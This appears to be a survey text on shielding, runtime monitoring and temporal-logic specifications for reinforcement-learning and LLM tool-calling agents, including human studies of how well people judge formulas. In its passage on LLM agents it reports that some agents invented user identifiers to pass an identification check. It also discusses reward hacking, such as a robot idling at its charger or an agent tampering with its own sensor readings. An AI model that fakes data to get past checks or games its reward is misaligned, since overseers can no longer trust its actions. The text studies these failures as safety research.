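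When sensors are noisy, the shield may not be able to tell whether an action is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) makes riskier actions less likely instead of blocking them. It multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a policy chooses "forward" with probability 0.8 and "brake" with 0.2, and the two are safe with probability 0.25 and 1, the new probabilities are 0.5 each. The chance of an unsafe action falls from 60% to 37.5%, but the shield doesn't guarantee safety.

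### An agent that depends on its shield

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. The second kind also works with a policy that is already trained.

A shield prevents accidents while the agent explores during training, but the designer has to decide what reward the agent should get when the shield replaces its action. Suppose the car's agent tries to accelerate at a gap of 8 metres and the shield brakes instead. If the agent receives the reward for braking as though it came from accelerating, it has no reason to stop trying to accelerate. A penalty for the blocked action discourages this, but the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield must stay on after training.

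According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents rely too much on the shield, which becomes a problem when it is suddenly switched off. They remember some good decisions but still have to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. The paper recommends gradually lowering the probability that the shield is applied, so that the agent starts to receive penalties for its own mistakes. This allows violations during training, so it suits tasks in which a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous.

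Adding the shield only at deployment can cause the opposite problem. A car that learned on dry roads to follow closely and brake late would keep triggering the shield on a wet one. The interventions would satisfy the distance clause but could put the car in situations it rarely met in training, where it might fail to settle. Engineers therefore have to test the policy and the shield together, because the policy alone forms a different closed loop.

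### Why a shield can't force progress

A shield intervenes at the last moment when the agent can still avoid a violation. Safety requirements have such a moment because every violation happens at a definite step. A requirement like "eventually reach the dock" has no such moment if there is no deadline, because a spacecraft that has waited for a year can still set off. The shield can block actions that would make the dock unreachable, such as using too much fuel, but there is never a reason for it to block one more second of waiting.

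Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) state this limit explicitly in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. Their formulas state that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the agent will meet certain guarantees, which can include goals it must reach repeatedly. They prove that these goals stay achievable from every state the agent visits, but note that the shield does not make the agent reach them.

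A deadline turns the goal into a safety requirement, as with the visits to chargers. For the car's settling clause, a shield could track the time left and take over when the car has just enough time to reach the band. But this works only if the car can meet the deadline whatever happens. If the car in front can pull away faster than the follower can accelerate, no action guarantees a gap of 15 metres or less, so a shield can't enforce the clause.

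Assumptions about the environment can also fail during a run. Georgescu and colleagues use the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Their system pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and computes a new shield. If no shield exists for the new assumption, the system also replaces the engineers' requirements with weaker ones that it generates itself.

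### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent works by calling software tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. *Soteria* (2026) defines a run of the agent as a sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. This sequence is a trace, so temporal rules can apply to it. Such rules are useful because whether a call is harmful can depend on what came before it. For example, looking up an order is a breach of privacy if the customer has not yet been identified.

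*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. A developer can require, for example, that a customer be successfully identified before any request for order details, and that the order belong to that customer. Whenever the model generates a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a logical solver to check whether the longer trace still obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to generate a different call before anything runs.

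| Model | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed in line with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

Agent-C reached 100% conformance on all its benchmarks, which is expected because it checks every call in advance. The agents also completed more tasks, which is more informative because it shows that they usually found an acceptable way to continue.

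Finite traces, monitors and the replacement of actions carry over from physical systems to agents that call tools. The limit on liveness does too, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rule about what must come first. However, tool calls are events rather than signals. A customer is either identified or not, so there is no margin from which to compute robustness. There is also no model of the dynamics to predict what a customer or a website will do next, so Agent-C can't compute a winning region and checks only one call ahead. This is enough for rules about what must come first, because the agent can always leave out a call, whereas a car at 7.9 metres can't stop instantly. It would not be enough for a rule that the agent must close every account it opens within an hour, because the closing tool might fail.

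In software, unlike on the road, a supervisor can try out an action on a copy first. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that runs each tool call on a copy of the system's state and carries it out only if the result obeys the rules. In simulated missions, such as medical evacuations, most runs without this check reached a forbidden state, and no run with it did. Four in five runs with a refused call still reached an acceptable outcome. The protection can fail if some tools bypass the check or someone forges the evidence it uses.

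*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing dynamics with a Markov chain learned from earlier runs. Like a conformal prediction of a run's outcome, the chain allows a warning before anything has gone wrong. In the paper's example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The chain's states record facts such as whether the stove is on and where the agent is. ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Prompting the household agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but left more tasks unfinished. The chain describes how the agent behaved in the recorded runs, so a new model or a new kind of task may require new recordings.

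*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study they highlight, supervisors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past the identification check. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding rests on a single study. Agent-C did far better on tasks from the same benchmark family, perhaps because its rule also checks who owns the order and because the model must produce an acceptable call after each refusal.

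## Whether the formula says what people meant

Someone who accepts a proof about an agent has to trust the formula instead of the network. If the formula permits a crash, the agent can crash even with a correct proof and a perfect shield. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its written requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who observes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them.

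### Formulas that permit the wrong thing

Suppose a robot must stop within two seconds whenever an alarm sounds:

G(alarm → F[0,2] stopped)

A run in which no alarm sounds satisfies the formula vacuously, because the "if" part is never true. A robot that would ignore an alarm can therefore pass any number of tests in which no alarm sounds. If true-or-false statements score +∞ or −∞, each of these runs gets a robustness of +∞. A tester can detect the problem by replacing "stopped" with "false", which turns the formula into "the alarm never sounds". A run that also satisfies this version doesn't show whether the robot would stop. The cruise-control proof by Hashemi and colleagues was vacuous in this way, because the gap from which the car had to recover never occurred. Training makes the problem worse, since an agent that can stay out of the alarm's range earns the full reward without learning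 to stop.

A formula can also omit a requirement. "The spacecraft is within 0.1 metres of the dock at some time in the next ten seconds" is true of a spacecraft that rams the dock at full speed. Readers assume a gentle arrival, but the formula needs a separate clause to limit speed.

Time bounds are easy to get wrong because tools measure time in different units. An engineer who writes G[0,60](d ≥ 4) may mean 60 seconds, while the monitor counts samples and receives ten per second. The monitor then checks only the first six seconds, and a collision after seven seconds doesn't affect the verdict.

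Even a well-written formula depends on how its basic statements are computed. If a camera overestimates distances by 20% in fog, a true gap of 3.75 metres between two cars is measured as 4.5. The run then satisfies "the gap is at least 4 metres" with a margin of half a metre, and a proof about the measured gap would still be valid, although the cars are too close.

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants it to return to its charger at least every ten minutes and writes G F[0,600] charger. A robot that never leaves the charger satisfies this formula. "Return" implies that the robot leaves in between, but the formula only requires it to be at the charger that often. The owner could add that the robot must also be off the charger at some time in every ten minutes, but a robot that just rolls half a metre away and back would satisfy that too. Because the owner wants clean floors, the formula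 has to require them.

### Reward hacking

The idle robot is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Manganaris and colleagues consider reward hacking a failure of ordinary reward functions, and hope that formal specifications will make policies behave more as intended.

A formula does prevent some mismatches between the reward and what people meant. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for each delivery and −5 for each collision. A robot that makes ten deliveries and crashes once still gets a total of 5. If the reward is instead 1 for a run that satisfies "deliver the boxes and never collide" and 0 otherwise, no number of deliveries can make up for a crash in the same run. The robot also has no incentive to keep collecting rewards for partial progress, as the cart did when it stayed near its first target and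 got 2 per step.

Other kinds remain, and they arise in two places. The reward may differ from the formula, for instance when researchers smooth the score or maximise expected robustness. A tester can detect the resulting failures by counting the runs that satisfy the formula. The formula may also differ from what people want. The idle robot gets the right verdict in every run, so simulations and proofs that use only the formula won't reveal the problem. Similarly, an agent whose actions affect its sensors could learn to change the measured gap instead of the real one. Someone who knows what the robot is for has to notice these faults, either in the formula or in the robot's behaviour.

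### Testing whether people can judge a specification

Researchers often describe temporal-logic formulas as interpretable, meaning that people can understand from them how a system will behave. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of this and found 25 papers published from 2012 to 2022 that claimed interpretability for temporal logic. Three cited relevant social science research, and none had people other than its authors interpret the resulting formulas.

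They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. They also saw an STL specification that limited the blue team's movements. They had to choose one of three answers:

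- every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game
- no plan can satisfy the specification
- some plan satisfies the specification but loses.

Each participant read an explanation of the notation and did practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. The specifications came as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants received a small payment for each correct answer, and the best performers could earn an extra $25.

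Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they had found one winning plan, when they should have considered every plan. This habit is dangerous in someone checking a safety requirement, because they need to find any bad plans the specification allows.

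Confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy. Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. Most participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Neither did the length or nesting of the formulas, although all of them were fairly short.

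We can't infer from these results how well an experienced engineer would check a familiar system. The training was brief, the game was artificial, and mistakes cost participants less than a dollar each. Few participants were experts, and people who use formal methods at work seldom check specifications by hand. The question was demanding because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allows. A computer could have answered it, because one can define exactly what counts as winning the game. Siu and colleagues needed such a definition to mark the answers, but people's judgement is most necessary when nobody has managed to write down what they want.

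### Does practice help?

In a second experiment from the same laboratory, Hurley and colleagues tried to improve performance. They asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. The other two had to support each "valid" answer with three example runs that won and each "invalid" answer with one that lost. In one of these two groups, a monitor rejected runs that violated the specification.

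| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Example runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs checked by a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, which probably raised the average.

In the group without a monitor, 34% of the example runs violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers came with runs that satisfied it more often than right answers did. Some participants therefore seem to have reached the right answer through a losing run that the specification forbade. Three winning runs are weak evidence for "valid", since an invalid specification can also allow many winning runs.

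The second experiment confirms that the task is hard for people with little training, but it doesn't confirm the lean towards "valid", because accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. One participant described a promising strategy of imagining a robot trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by showing people runs that barely satisfy the formula. A falsification tool could search for such runs, since it already looks for low robustness.

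*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports more encouragingly that people without training in logic did well at reading and writing queries in a version of LTL for finite runs. The queries described an agent's behaviour, and people's main errors were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and ignoring constraints on the run. The task was probably easier than writing a safety specification, which has to exclude all unwanted behaviour, because a query only has to describe behaviour that someone wants to see.

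### Common mistakes in LTL

People make more errors when writing formulas than when reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed. They surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers, mostly in formal methods, who had used LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

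| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For the robot with the alarm, this gives alarm → F stopped. That formula applies only to an alarm at the first moment, so any run that starts without an alarm satisfies it.

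Students made mistakes with "until" both when reading formulas and when writing them. About half of the students in 2021 wrongly thought that "φ until ψ" allows φ to continue for ever without ψ. Others thought that φ had to stop when ψ began. Some wrote "the red light stays on until it goes off" as G(red) U ¬red. No run that starts with the light on can satisfy this formula, because G(red) requires the light to stay on for ever and U requires it to go off eventually. An agent trained on the formula would learn to start with the light off if it could.

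Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether particular runs satisfied particular formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people had more difficulty recognising violations than satisfaction, which fits the lean towards "valid" in their own experiment. Greenman's participants were more accurate overall than Siu's, perhaps because they had studied LTL and had to judge only one run at a time.

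### Mining formulas from recordings

If people struggle to write formulas, a computer could try to infer them from examples. This is called specification mining, and Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, describe 15 methods for STL. In the simplest, an engineer supplies a template with a missing number, such as

G[0,6](d ≥ p)

and an algorithm finds values of p that fit the recordings. The following car's original trace has a smallest gap of 6 metres, so every p up to 6 fits. Choosing p = 0 would permit near-collisions. Some methods avoid such loose formulas by choosing the tightest one that fits, but p = 6 would forbid a perfectly acceptable gap of 5.5 metres. Nothing in the trace points to the 4 metres that the engineer had in mind.

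Labelled examples of bad behaviour narrow the choice. If someone marks a trace with a smallest gap of 3.5 metres as unacceptable, p must be above 3.5 and at most 6. Other methods use no labels and rely on bad runs being rare and looking different from good ones. If half of the recorded drivers follow too closely, such a method may classify close following as normal.

Some methods generate their own recordings from a simulated model. They start with a formula, search for a run that violates it, adjust the formula to allow that run, and repeat until the search fails. The final formula describes what the model does, which may not be what anyone wants. If the model includes a trained agent, verifying the agent against this formula would be circular, but an engineer may still discover unexpected behavior by reading it.

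*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) starts from trained policies that someone has classified as desirable or undesirable. Its algorithm looks for the smallest formula that is true of every desirable policy and false of every undesirable one. In the paper's office example, one possible formula requires the robot to get coffee and then reach the office with probability at least 0.9, and to never touch a decoration with probability at least 0.9. The formula reflects what people want only to the extent that the classified examples show it. If none of the undesirable policies had touched a decoration, the smallest formula would probably omit the second requirement.

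Mining thus checks whether a formula fits the examples, and a person still has to judge the formula. *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining*, by Fan and Kong, reviews 14 papers published since 2020, 12 of which learn from a fixed set of recordings. It lists better interaction with people as an open problem.

### Asking about the runs that matter

A program can do better by choosing which examples to ask about. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. It picks two, finds a run that satisfies one and violates the other, and asks whether the run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. If no run separates the two, they mean the same thing and the program drops one.

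For example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the program's best guess is that every pickup must have a later delivery. It asks about a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which this guess allows. The user rejects the run, and the program switches to

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

which is the intended formula. The whole process took 16 labelled runs, or 20 without an initial hint in plain language.

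In tests on 36 formulas, the program found the right one every time when it compared all the remaining candidates, which numbered up to 5.1 million at the start. It needed about 16 labelled runs on average when any sequence of events was possible, and between 12 and 13 in simulated environments. Roy and Huang prove that it will always find the intended formula if that formula is among the candidates and every answer is correct.

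Unlike mining from a fixed set, this method checks intent where the candidates disagree. An owner asked about a run in which the robot never leaves its charger would reject it, which would rule out the idle solution. But the questions can only involve events the program has labels for. If these are "pickup" and "deliver", no question will reveal that the robot mustn't run into people.

The experiments also used a simulated user that answered from the target formula and never made a mistake. A study with people was left to future work. Judging whether a run is acceptable is probably easier than judging a formula, but real users will sometimes answer wrongly, and one wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. Hints can also be wrong, and when the program used an incorrect hint to restrict its search, it found the right formula in only 54% to 74% of runs. The formulas were small, with at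 most seven symbols, and the program was given their size to within one.

In simulated environments, a version that compared only three candidates at a time asked slightly fewer questions but ended with a wrong formula in 135 runs. Testing each wrong formula on up to 300 random runs exposed only 21 of these errors. The other wrong formulas differed from the right one on at most 0.2% of random runs. Such a small difference can still matter because a trained agent doesn't act at random. If the behaviour on which the formulas differ brings more reward, the agent may produce it in every run.

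### Refining a formula that is hard to learn from

A formula can express the right task but give an agent too little guidance. Ambadkar and colleagues address this with AutoSpec, a program that changes the formula when training stalls. It examines the agent's attempts and can then shrink the target or safe region, add an intermediate destination, narrow the region from which a stage begins, or add a route through another stage. They prove that any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the original.

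In one navigation task, part of the target region was a trap from which the agent couldn't continue. Removing that part raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another task, adding an intermediate destination raised it from 20% to 90%. In a third, narrowing the starting region raised it from 40% to 80%, but some of this gain may come from excluding starting points from which the agent could not succeed. In a world of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised success from nearly 0 to about 60% with one learning algorithm. It failed with a second algorithm, which on several stages produced no successful runs for AutoSpec to work from.

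The proof concerns the original formula and doesn't show that the formula captures what its author meant. AutoSpec's new formula permits only runs that the original permitted, so it cannot introduce a new kind of bad behaviour. But AutoSpec doesn't check for bad behaviour that the original allowed, and the new formula may concentrate on exactly that behaviour if it is easiest for the agent. AutoSpec also takes its examples from the agent's successes, without anyone confirming that those successes were what they wanted.

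### Translating from ordinary language

Language models can now turn a written requirement into a formula, so people don't need to know the notation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a formula with correct syntax may still have the wrong meaning, and that people without training can't easily tell. The paper therefore has the model explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. These aids may help, but Siu and colleagues found that people preferred English specifications without judging them any more accurately, so the explanations need testing on people too.

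Sometimes the requirement itself is ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues asked people to formalise sentences containing the phrase "blue will turn on". The researchers meant that the blue light is on now or later, but some participants reasonably required it to be off first. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) adds a form of conformal prediction and a check on meaning to the translation. Conformal prediction needs examples with known correct answers, so a guarantee based on it depends on someone having already decided what the example sentences mean.

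A more direct remedy is to produce several translations and ask the user about a run that satisfies some of them but not others. For the blue light, the program could show a run in which the light is on from the start and stays on, and ask whether this counts as turning on. According to Roy and Huang, Gavran and colleagues built such a system for robot tasks in 2020. It starts from a description and one example run, then asks users about further runs. However, the system considers only a limited set of formulas, and the user's answers cannot add the intended one if it is missing.
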